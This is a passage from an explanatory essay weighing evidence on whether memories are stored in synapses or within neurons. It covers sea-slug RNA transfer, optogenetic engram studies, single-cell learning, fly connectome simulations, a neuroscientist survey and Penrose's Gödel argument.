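Another limitation is that the team counted contacts between neurons in dishes but tested memory in whole animals, where the reflex also passes through other neurons. Synaptic changes in those neurons might have survived the drugs. David Glanzman, who led the work, suggested that it might help people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease recover lost memories. Discover called that suggestion "a gigantic leap" beyond the findings.

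### How many synapses, or which ones?

In each of Chen's dishes, all the contacts joined the same two cells. When one contact disappeared and another grew a few micrometres away, the total strength of the connection stayed about the same. In a point neuron, that total is the weight, so the weight could stay constant while individual contacts changed. To restore the weight, the cell would need to record only how many contacts to grow.

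In a mammal's brain, a memory may depend on which of a neuron's many partners have strong connections. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses. Recording whether learning had strengthened each one would take 1,000 bits, while recording only how many it had strengthened would take about 10. That count would be the same for any two neurons with 200 strengthened synapses each, even if those synapses connected them to entirely different partners.

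Kelsey Martin and colleagues grew one sea-slug sensory neuron with two motor neurons and applied serotonin to only one of the two connections. That connection stayed stronger and the other did not change, although both depended on the sensory neuron's single nucleus. Something outside the nucleus must therefore have distinguished the two connections. Abraham and colleagues regard this result as perhaps the strongest argument against the idea that memories are stored in the nucleus.

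Chen and colleagues accept that they cannot explain how a nucleus would make a replacement contact grow between the right two cells. One speculative answer is that neurons exchange molecules directly. Active neurons release a protein called Arc in small packets that contain RNA, and neighbouring neurons take them in. But the packets would have to identify particular partners, which no one has shown they do.

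Memory could also be stored partly in the nucleus and partly in the connections between neurons. In Chen's dishes, the number of contacts never fell below its starting level, so the two cells always stayed connected. The surviving contacts could store which cells are connected, while the nucleus stores how strong their connections should be overall. This would be enough for a reflex that strengthens as a whole, but not for a memory that requires one neuron to keep a strong connection with one partner and a weak one with another. Mace and colleagues recommend thinking of an engram as a causal pattern that different physical structures can produce, and memory stored in both places would fit that description.

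### Can RNA carry a memory into another animal?

Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues in Glanzman's laboratory shocked sea slugs on two consecutive days, extracted RNA from their nervous systems and injected it into animals that had never been shocked (*RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, 2018). Each injection required tissue from four or five donors. A day later, the seven recipients withdrew their siphons for an average of 38 seconds when touched. Seven others, given RNA from unshocked donors, withdrew theirs for about 5 seconds.

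The effect seems to require DNA methylation, as ordinary sensitization does. Seven animals given a methylation-blocking drug after the injection withdrew for 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds for three that did not get the drug.

The team also applied the RNA to neurons in dishes. Sensory neurons treated with RNA from shocked donors produced 57% more spikes in response to the same current than they had a day earlier. Those treated with RNA from unshocked donors produced 36% fewer. Motor neurons did not become more excitable, and they do not in trained animals either. The effect on synapses was weaker. Their average strength did not change significantly, although 5 of the 32 treated connections more than doubled in strength and no connection in the comparison groups did.

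Bédécarrats and colleagues conclude that RNA is enough to generate an engram for sensitization. Abraham and colleagues, who include Glanzman, go further and call the results "difficult—perhaps impossible—to reconcile" with the theory that synapses store memories. That overstates the case, because the injected RNA might cause the recipient's nervous system to change its own synapses. Bédécarrats and colleagues suggest that the RNA altered pathways they did not measure.

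A more modest interpretation is that the RNA makes the recipient more reactive without transferring a memory. Shocks injure and stress an animal, and stressed cells make different RNA. If some of this RNA makes sensory neurons fire more readily, the recipient will overreact to a touch, much as it might in response to a hormone. Sensitization experiments can't distinguish this effect from a transferred memory, because the donors have learned only to react more strongly. A better test would use donors that had learned different things. One group could learn that smell A comes before a shock and another that smell B does, with the same number of shocks for each. If recipients then avoided only the smell that their own donors had learned about, the RNA would be carrying something specific to what those donors learned.

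The history of memory transfer is another reason for caution. In the early 1960s, James McConnell reported that untrained flatworms acquired memories by eating trained ones, and other researchers soon reported transferring learning between rats by injecting RNA. Many attempts to repeat these results failed. Critics attributed the positive results to stress or arousal in the donors, or to poor controls, and the field died out. Bédécarrats and colleagues studied a reflex whose neurons biologists know well, so they could check the behavioural result in single cells. But their groups were small, and the objection about stress still applies.

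A 2014 study by Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler reported that the offspring of rodents trained to fear a smell also responded to it, and linked this to changes in DNA methylation. Eggs and sperm have no synapses, so anything inherited through them would have to be stored in another form. But a changed sensitivity to one smell is much simpler than a memory of an event, and the offspring would still have to build the synapses that produce the response.

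### Memories that light brought back

Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, recovered a much richer memory in mice. While the mice learned to fear a box in which they received shocks, a genetic system labelled the active neurons in the hippocampus by making them produce a channel that opens in response to light. Immediately after training, the researchers gave some of the mice anisomycin. These mice later showed little fear of the box, but when the researchers shone light on the labelled neurons, the mice froze as if they remembered the shocks.

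The drug left the labelled neurons without the stronger synapses and extra dendritic spines that usually accompany a lasting memory, and that labelled neurons had in mice not given the drug. The memory therefore survived without synaptic strengthening, at least at the synapses the team measured.

However, labelled neurons in one part of the hippocampus were still preferentially connected to labelled neurons in the next part, with or without the drug, so the experiment did not show that memory survives the loss of connections. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the memory might lie in this pattern of connections, and that stronger synapses make it easier to retrieve. As Abraham and colleagues point out, supporters of the synaptic theory can accept this account, because it still places the memory in the synapses between particular cells.

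Abraham and colleagues note that it is unclear whether learning creates new synapses or activates silent ones, and how either change could survive a drug that stops protein production. The drug may have blocked production only partly, or left changes intact at synapses that no one measured.

A memory depends partly on which neurons belong to it. The researchers had labeled those neurons before giving the drug, so the light also supplied information that the mice might not have been able to retrieve on their own. Switching on the labeled neurons showed that they could still trigger fear, but the experiment could not show that molecules inside them held a description of the box.

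### Editing the marks in memory cells

Newer tools can change the marks at one place on the DNA without altering its sequence. Coda, Gräff and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, combined these tools with labelling like Ryan's. They edited the region that controls the gene for Arc in the hippocampal neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a place. Edits that made the gene harder to read weakened the mice's memory, and edits that made it easier to read strengthened it. The edits worked on both new and older memories, and the researchers could reverse them in the same animal.

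*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) reports that fear training changes methylation, a kind of mark on DNA, in about 9% of the genes in a rat's hippocampus. Changing the methylation of one of these genes was enough to affect memory. This evidence is direct, whereas earlier studies had mostly used drugs that act on many genes at once.

But Arc protein regulates the number of AMPA receptors at a synapse, so an edit to its gene probably changes how well synapses work. Coda's edits also made the memory stronger or weaker without changing what the mice remembered. They therefore don't meet Gershman's proposed test, which would require an edit that created a false memory, such as fear of a box in which nothing had happened.

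### Learning without any synapses

Single-celled organisms have no synapses, so anything they learn must be stored in some other way. Gershman, Balbi, Gallistel and their colleagues argue that these organisms can learn. Their evidence comes mainly from forgotten experiments by the psychologist Beatrice Gelber.

In 1952 Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire into a drop of liquid containing *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. On every third dip, the wire was coated with bacteria. After this training, more of the organisms clung to a clean wire than before. Dipping a clean wire every time had no such effect. Gelber later reported that the response lasted up to 12 hours.

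Donald Jensen objected that bacteria had come off the wire and stayed in the liquid, so the organisms were gathering where the food was. Gelber replied that stirring between trials should have dispersed the bacteria. Two other researchers then repeated Gelber's result, but the response disappeared if they stirred the liquid vigorously after training.

Leftover bacteria explain the sudden loss more simply than learning does. Gershman and colleagues propose that stirring taught the organisms that the wire no longer predicted food, since bacteria were now everywhere, and animals do stop responding to a signal when food is just as likely without it. Better evidence comes from a 1979 study by Todd Hennessey and colleagues, who trained *Paramecium* to avoid a vibration that came before an electric shock. The organisms did not learn when vibrations and shocks came at unrelated times, and there was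 no leftover food to confuse the result. Some retained the response for 24 hours. Other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, so the case for this kind of learning is promising but not settled.

Researchers have firmer evidence for simpler learning in *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism. In 1906 Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that a repeatedly irritated *Stentor* tries one response after another. It bends away, reverses the beating of its hairs, contracts, and finally lets go and swims off. A later team failed to repeat this, but had used a different species. In 2019 Joseph Dexter and colleagues tested the species Jennings had used and confirmed his account.

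*Stentor* also learns to ignore harmless taps, which is called habituation. In *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2023), Rajan and colleagues used a machine to deliver taps of a fixed strength and tracked each organism separately. Contractions became gradually less common across the group, but each organism switched abruptly from usually contracting to usually not contracting, at different times. A model with only two internal states fitted this behaviour, so a habituated organism may have stored little more than one bit about the taps.

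Human cells outside the nervous system can also respond to the timing of past events. Students remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they study all at once, and biologists have found this spacing effect in many animals. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) looked for it in two lines of human cells, one from kidney tissue and the other from a tumour of nerve tissue, in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*. They gave the cells a gene for a glowing protein and put that gene under the control of CREB, a molecule that switches on genes needed for long-term memory. To imitate learning, they exposed the cells to pulses of chemicals that activate the same signalling pathways as learning does in neurons.

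Four spaced pulses produced more of the glowing protein than one continuous pulse, and production continued for longer. The spaced pulses also activated CREB and another signalling protein, ERK, more strongly. Blocking either protein eliminated the advantage of spacing.

The result undermines one possible argument for synapses, because if ordinary signalling pathways respond better to spaced pulses, the spacing effect in animals is not evidence that memory requires a network. But a cell that stays more active after four pulses holds no information about what the pulses represented, and nothing it did afterwards depended on any learned information. A thermostat that recovers slowly after each adjustment could also react differently to one long disturbance and four short ones.

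None of this shows that neurons use the same abilities to store an animal's memories. *Paramecium* has many of the molecules that help neurons learn, including calcium channels and enzymes that respond to calcium, but evolution often reuses old machinery and may have reused these molecules to control synapses.

### A state, a quantity or a whole memory

The experiments differ greatly in how much information a cell would have had to hold.

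| What the cell would hold | Best evidence | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting state, such as "alert" or "ignore this" | Habituation in *Stentor*, spaced pulses in human cells, and the sea-slug experiments of Chen and colleagues and Bédécarrats and colleagues | One bit, or one adjustable level |
| A specific learned quantity | The timed pauses in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* | A few bits |
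| The content of a rich memory, such as a place or an event | None so far | Unknown, but probably far more than a few bits |

There is good evidence that neurons can hold lasting internal states, and most neuroscientists would readily accept it. A neuron that becomes more excitable after an injury can stay that way without any change in its synapses. This state can affect behaviour for a long time, but it is the same for every cell the neuron connects to.

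The Purkinje cell findings challenge the usual view more strongly, because an ordinary synaptic weight does not specify a delay. They show that a list of synaptic weights could omit something an animal has learned. It is less clear how far this extends beyond the cerebellum, where a few cells control one well-defined movement and each needs to store only one interval.

Many quantities, each stored in a different cell, could in principle add up to a rich memory. The brain would then have to track which cell held which quantity and combine them, and connections between the cells are the obvious way to do that. The mouse's fear of a particular box is among the richest memories in these experiments, and the connections between the labelled cells were still there when light brought it back.

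## How much do synapses and wiring explain?

Researchers can test the orthodox view that memory and behaviour depend mainly on connections between neurons in two ways. They can weaken or strengthen chosen synapses and see how this affects a memory. They can also simulate a nervous system from its wiring diagram, using model neurons with almost no internal processes, and check how much the simulation gets right.

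### Switching a fear memory off and on

An animal that hears a tone just before a shock learns to fear the tone. On the synaptic account, learning strengthens the synapses between the fibres that carry the sound and neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction* describes a 2014 experiment in which Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues made these fibres sensitive to light, then paired light with a shock. The animals learned to be afraid. Slow pulses of light, which weaken these synapses, later removed the fear, and rapid pulses, which strengthen them, brought it back.

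*Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports similar results in mice that had learned to fear a real tone. The researchers weakened the synapses with light 24 hours after training. The mice then froze much less at the tone, and the effect was still there up to 14 days later. Their fear of the place where they had been shocked did not change, so the treatment had not simply made them calmer. Strengthening the synapses again restored their fear of the tone.

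In another experiment, described in *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient for context fear*, researchers labelled amygdala neurons that were active while mice explored a harmless box, and others that were active during shocks in a different box. After the researchers used light to strengthen synapses in this circuit, the mice froze in fear in the harmless box. Strengthening only the inputs linked to the harmless box did not have this effect. Pulsing the light once a second, which weakens synapses, returned freezing to its original level.

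No one has yet passed Gershman's test by creating a specific false memory through molecules, but researchers have come much closer by changing synapses. However, the light they use to change synapses also makes neurons fire, which could alter molecules in the nucleus. Strengthening synapses this way is therefore more like artificial training than setting their weights directly.

### Erasing a skill by shrinking spines

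In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues altered synapses more directly, by shrinking spines. Larger spines tend to have stronger synapses, according to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*. The team made a light-sensitive version of Rac1, a protein that affects the shape of spines, and modified it to collect in spines that had recently formed or grown, so that blue light would shrink them.

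Researchers trained mice to run on a rotating rod, and the training gave them more new and enlarged spines in the motor cortex than untrained mice had. *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* describes how the mice lost the skill and soon fell off when the researchers shone light on that area. The mice could still perform a different task they had learned earlier, according to *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*, so the light had not just made them clumsy.

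The experiment is better evidence about the first day of a memory than about where the brain keeps it for years. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that the light disrupted the skill if the team used it immediately after training or a day later, but not two days later. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues think that by the second day the protein had collected in spines that had grown for unrelated reasons. The skill may also have stopped depending on the original spines.

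### How a synapse could stay strong while its proteins change

Todd Sacktor's group has long argued that PKMζ, the enzyme that Langille and Brown favour, lets a synapse keep its strength as its proteins are replaced. Other researchers challenged the idea after finding that mice without PKMζ could still form memories. The group's answer is that other molecules compensate in these mice, as Morris (2016) discusses in *Forget me not*.

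This left the question of how PKMζ stays at the right synapses. In 2024 Sacktor's group reported that PKMζ binds to KIBRA, a scaffolding protein, when synapses undergo long-term potentiation. *Oligomer logic of memory molecules* explains that the lasting potentiation and long-term memories disappear if researchers break this bond or stop it from forming.

On this theory, KIBRA marks a strengthened synapse and holds PKMζ there, and PKMζ keeps the synapse strong. When one molecule breaks down, a new one takes its place. Individual PKMζ molecules last for hours or days, but *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* reports that PKMζ levels stay raised for at least a month in the parts of hippocampal neurons that were active during learning.

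A single pair of molecules would not be enough, because it would soon degrade. Sacktor's team therefore proposes that several pairs join into a cluster, in which the cell can replace molecules one at a time. Suppose a cluster has three pairs and can rebuild itself as long as one remains. If each pair were missing 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be missing at once only a millionth of the time. The team used AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, to look for places where the pairs could join. It identified one at the binding site of a drug that disrupts the KIBRA–PKMζ interaction, but this is a prediction, not a direct observation of the clusters.

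Memory loss after interfering with KIBRA also needs careful interpretation. According to *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family*, mice have trouble with spatial memory if they have no KIBRA in certain neurons, or if they have about two and a half times the normal amount. Synapses may need a balanced supply of KIBRA to work properly, whether or not it helps to store memories.

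Even if the theory is right, it supports only the weak form of the molecular hypothesis, because what the animal has learned still depends on which synapses have these molecules.

### Storing a memory or expressing it

Defenders of molecular memory can reply that the brain expresses memories through synapses but stores them elsewhere. Similarly, unplugging a loudspeaker stops the music and plugging it back in restores it, even though the cable doesn't store the recording. Memories can survive some synaptic changes. Ryan's mice, for example, recovered a fear memory without the usual synaptic strengthening.

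Nabavi's animals also recovered their fear when rapid pulses of light strengthened the synapses that slow pulses had weakened. The rapid pulses strengthen many synapses as a group, so they could not have reset each one to the value it had after training. The slow pulses may have weakened all the synapses but left the differences between them. Or the animals may have needed only one overall weight, because they only had to remember that a certain input meant danger. A record inside the cells would also explain the recovery.

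*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) gives another example, in which spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear at low temperatures and reappear in the same places when the tissue warms up. Something must preserve their locations. It could be molecules in the dendrite or simply the ends of the axons, if they stay where they were.

An experiment that separates storage from expression would need a memory with specific content and a reminder that contains none of it. Researchers could train eight groups of animals, each to fear a different tone. They would then return the relevant synapses to their state before training, check that this had worked, and give every animal the same reminder, such as a shock with no tone.

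If each group again feared its own tone, the information must have survived outside the synapses the researchers had reset. If the animals feared all the tones equally, or none of them, those synapses probably held the information.

The reverse experiment would copy the synaptic changes from a trained animal into an untrained one. If the untrained animal then feared the correct tone, synaptic weights would be enough to store the memory. The researchers would have to set each synapse without making the neurons fire, in case firing also stored information inside the cells. No one can do this yet. Nabavi's light acts on whole groups of fibres, and Hayashi-Takagi's tool can shrink spines but not restore them.

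### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Wiring diagrams of the brain, called connectomes, provide another test of the orthodox view. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace the neurons from slice to slice. They can then count the synapses between each pair of neurons and use software to predict from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. The images don't directly show how strong the synapses are or how each neuron responds to its inputs.

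Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled these gaps with very simple assumptions. They simulated 127,400 neurons from the brain of an adult fruit fly, treating each as a point neuron. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls with each input, and then drifts back towards rest. If it passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets.

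Every neuron in the model has the same settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, the only value the team adjusted. By the model's equations, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses are active at once, or if fewer are active repeatedly in quick succession.

The team chose 0.275 so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would activate a motor neuron that helps extend its mouthparts. That response is therefore not an independent test. But when they shuffled the connection weights, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation when the weights were correct.

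A harder test involved 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The team activated each type in the model and, using light, in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types had no effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. A better measure of the model's success is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues checked, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the 106 types, 84% agreed.

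Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would make a fly less likely to extend its mouthparts, except when sugar was very strong, and experiments confirmed both effects. In the circuit that makes flies clean their antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that cell. In the model, the second group also activates inhibitory neurons that cancel its direct effect.

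### Using a task to fill in what the map leaves out

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, and let settings differ between types. The wiring fixed which neurons were connected and the relative strength of many connections. This left 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, compared with more than a million if the wiring had also been unknown.

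The team used deep learning to find values that let the network detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from real flies. They compared the ten best of 50 trained networks with results from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond mainly when light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. The ten networks' median prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 neuron types for which biologists knew it. The networks also correctly identified two well-known groups of motion-detecting neurons.

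Wiring alone was not enough. Networks with the correct wiring but random settings predicted neurons' preferences for brighter or dimmer light well, but not their responses to the direction of motion. Even after training, only some of the 50 networks had one type of neuron responding to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In the others, it responded to downward motion or had no preference. The group with the correct response performed the task best, but its average error was only slightly lower than that of the group that preferred the opposite direction (5.297 compared with 5.316).

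These two models provide strong evidence that wiring explains much of how a fly senses and reacts to the world. They provide much less evidence about memory. Brain wiring is similar from fly to fly, and the models reproduce behaviour that is mostly unlearned. A connectome could explain all of that behaviour and still leave out what an individual fly had learned during its life.

### Giving the simulated fly a body

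In 2026 several groups connected such models to simulated bodies. In March the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of the fly walking, cleaning itself and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company combined Shiu's brain model with Lappalainen's visual model and an existing simulation of a fly's body. The team decided by hand how activity in a few neurons would affect movement, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, handled the walking. The simulated vision had little influence on the fly's behavior. The company cautions that the demonstration does not prove structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

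Bing Wen Brunton's team showed that realistic movement can be misleading. They connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body and trained a network to translate between them, and the fly walked (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Any model with trained parts therefore needs to be compared with a version whose wiring is scrambled. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the demonstrations that followed the release of a male fly's connectome, in which simulated flies appeared to play video games. In some of these, a flexible trained program contributed so much to the behavior that the connectome hardly mattered.

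Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this problem by training neither the brain nor its links to the body. They built a network of 172,433 neurons, with the same settings as Shiu's, from a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord (the equivalent of a spinal cord). One fixed rule converted smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons, and another converted activity in motor neurons into leg movements. Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 odour sources across nine arenas.

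| Version of the fly | Average number of odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Scrambled wiring, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 5.80 |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

The wiring clearly mattered, but a hand-written rule calculated which way to turn from the difference in smell between the fly's left and right sides. The mushroom body contributed a single number, which set how strongly the fly approached or avoided the smell. When the researchers fixed that number near its usual value, flies without a mushroom body reached every source in a simpler arena.

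The same network could learn to avoid an odour. The researchers weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body when the odour coincided with a punishment signal. All 20 flies had reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But the punishment signal alone had almost the same effect, so the flies had not learned to link the two. They learned the link only after the researchers reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of the value that the map implied. The model shows that synaptic weights could hold this kind of memory, though the researchers had chosen in advance which synapses would change.

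许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes a forthcoming, more detailed body model from the Janelia Research Campus in the US. It connects the fly's motor neurons to 96 leg muscles, and its sensory neurons to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the researchers prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord were active in patterns like those in living flies. This model uses machine learning, so a comparison with scrambled wiring would be useful too.

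### What the fly models get wrong

Biologists know what many fly neurons do, so they can often suggest why a model has failed.

| Failure | Likely reason | What the model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron that triggers escape does not activate the motor neuron for jumping (Minnick and colleagues) | The two cells are also joined by an electrical synapse, which lets current flow directly between them | A connection that the map did not record |
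| Steering neurons turn the fly the wrong way (Minnick and colleagues) | They work partly by reducing activity on one side, but the simulated neurons start out silent | Ongoing activity |
| About 68% of the mushroom body's main neurons respond to an odour, compared with 5–10% in real flies (Minnick and colleagues) | The model treats one class of synapse as too strong | Correct synaptic strengths |
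| A neuron called Phantom does not trigger feeding (Shiu and colleagues) | It may inhibit another inhibitory neuron, which is already silent in the model | Ongoing activity |
| A neuron called Usnea does not affect feeding (Shiu and colleagues) | It may release neuropeptides, small proteins that can act on distant cells | Chemical signals between cells |

The team could repair the first failure by adding the missing electrical connection by hand. Background activity also helped with the second failure and made one of the steering neurons turn the fly in the right direction.

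These failures mostly concern signals between cells. Ongoing activity is a partial exception, because processes inside some neurons may make them fire without any input. Internal structure also clearly matters for one neuron in Lappalainen's visual model. This cell, CT1, spans the whole optic lobe, and its parts are so well separated electrically that the team had to treat it as hundreds of small units.

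Many of the other neurons in that region are small enough to work well as single units. Mammalian pyramidal neurons are much larger and have more complicated dendrites, so a method that works for flies may leave out more of what happens in a human brain.

### Why the worm is still hard to simulate

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, researchers still can't predict from the diagram alone how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system. They have enough computing power, since *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes simulating the far larger fly brain on an experimental chip.

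*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) lists a worm simulation by Zhao and colleagues among recent advances in large-scale modelling. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* mentions whole-brain worm models that combine the wiring with recordings of neural activity. Fitting a model to recordings can make it more accurate, but also makes it harder to tell how much the wiring explains.

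Predictions for the worm have done poorly partly because the tests were harder. Many of Shiu's predictions for the fly were about whether activating one neuron would make another fire at all. In the worm, researchers have measured how signals spread between neurons and compared this with the wiring. Fly models also do less well on stricter tests. Minnick's network met every requirement for only 7 of the 15 pathways the team tested.

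One possible explanation is that the worm's diagram omits the strength of its synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues showed how much this can matter. They built artificial networks to recognize handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct them from their wiring. When the original networks had 10% of all possible connections, the activity of the reconstructed neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 with the originals. With 80% of possible connections, it was 0.38. When the team also supplied rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case.

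The artificial neurons in this test had no hidden memories or complicated dendrites, so the wiring was misleading only because it left out the weights. A connectome's failure to predict an animal's behaviour is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the animal's neurons store or compute much internally.

Chemical signals are another possibility. Shiu and colleagues interpret the mismatch between the worm's wiring and its activity as a sign that signals outside synapses are important. Neuropeptides can travel between cells that share no synapse, so a wiring diagram omits these routes. They can also change how the same circuit behaves when an animal is hungry or alarmed.

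Differences inside the neurons probably matter too. Two cells with identical connections can respond differently if they have different ion channels, and modellers do not know every cell's channels. But many of these differences would only change the settings of a simple model neuron, such as how quickly it responds. They would support the stronger claims about intelligence inside neurons only if the cells performed operations that a simple model neuron could not, or held learned information absent from the synapses.

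Researchers could test the explanations one at a time. They could first measure the strengths of the worm's synapses, add them to a model and see how much its predictions improved. They could then test whether the wiring predicts activity better in worms that cannot release neuropeptides. If it did so by a wide margin, neuropeptides would account for much of what the wiring diagram is missing. If predictions were still poor after both steps, processes inside the cells would become a more likely explanation.

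### What neuroscientists believe

In 2016 Poo and colleagues, in *What is memory?*, described "a clear consensus" that engrams are stored in particular groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested that claim by surveying 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of the 312, 33 had published on engrams or related subjects, and 279 had taken part in a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

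About 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". They were more divided over whether someone could in principle read a specific memory from a perfect snapshot of a brain, including its molecules. About 46% thought so, and 32% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity, while only 5.2% chose quantum-level properties.

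The survey also asked whether a brain preserved with existing chemical methods, under ideal conditions, would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some memories. The median estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among engram researchers and 50% in the conference group, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could easily be due to chance.

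Respondents' median estimates for the first successful whole brain emulation were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded, and those who did may have had unusual views. Most respondents also came from a field that studies circuits and computation, so they may be more likely than molecular biologists to favour connections.

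A majority also thought that reading a memory from a brain would require identifying and locating at least some individual biomolecules. This view is compatible with memories being stored in synaptic strengths.

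## Could neurons use quantum effects that ordinary computers cannot reproduce?

Of the three versions of the hypothesis, only Penrose and Hameroff's implies that no digital computer could reproduce human thought. Penrose first concluded from a theorem in mathematical logic that no program could reproduce human understanding, and later looked for a process in neurons that might explain why.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

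A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof, precise enough for a computer to check every step. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence that means, in effect, "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. So if F is sound, meaning it proves only truths, F cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

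In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem separates people from machines. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains, a machine that proves theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so there is a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a person can see that this sentence is true, so the person is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms creates a new machine, which has its own Gödel sentence.

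But a person can see that the sentence is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that the system behind human reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence. Penrose published a new version of the argument in 1994 that does not require anyone to analyse the system. Penrose (1996) restates it in a reply to critics, roughly as follows:

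1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof that people could in principle accept. Call this assumption "I am F".
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so if I am F, F is sound.
3. Add the statement "I am F" to F to make a larger system, F′. If I am F, F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out, from the assumption that I am F, that this sentence is true. F′ contains my methods of proof and the same assumption, so it should be able to do that too.
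6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system, and therefore to any computer program.

Penrose applies the argument only to "P-sentences", which state that a particular computation never stops. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check the even numbers one by one and stop at the first exception, so the conjecture is true if the program runs for ever.

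### Can people know that their reasoning is sound?

The standard reply is to reject step 2, because human reasoning may be unsound, or it may be sound without anyone being able to know this for certain. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, takes the second position. He argues that certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a computer.

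Chalmers concludes that the contradiction in Penrose's argument comes from the claim to know one's own soundness, not from the assumption that a formal system captures the mind. A similar contradiction arises without any mention of computers or formal systems. Suppose someone is certain that everything they are certain of is true, and they read the sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence". If they became certain of it, it would be false, so they conclude that they never will. But that is what the sentence states, so they are now certain of it, which makes it false.

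Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if the reasoner may assert only P-sentences, because the sentence that causes the paradox is not a P-sentence. He describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones, and that can trust itself without contradiction. But he acknowledges that this reasoner is not a computer. A computer program that was certain of its own soundness could deduce that it was consistent, which is a P-sentence. Gödel showed that no consistent formal system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The example shows that a non-computable mind could trust itself, but not that human minds trust themselves with the certainty the argument requires.

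Mathematicians also make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose answers that such errors are correctable, and that the argument concerns what mathematicians could see in principle. But being able to correct errors does not make mathematicians certain that none remain, and a program can also find and correct its own mistakes.

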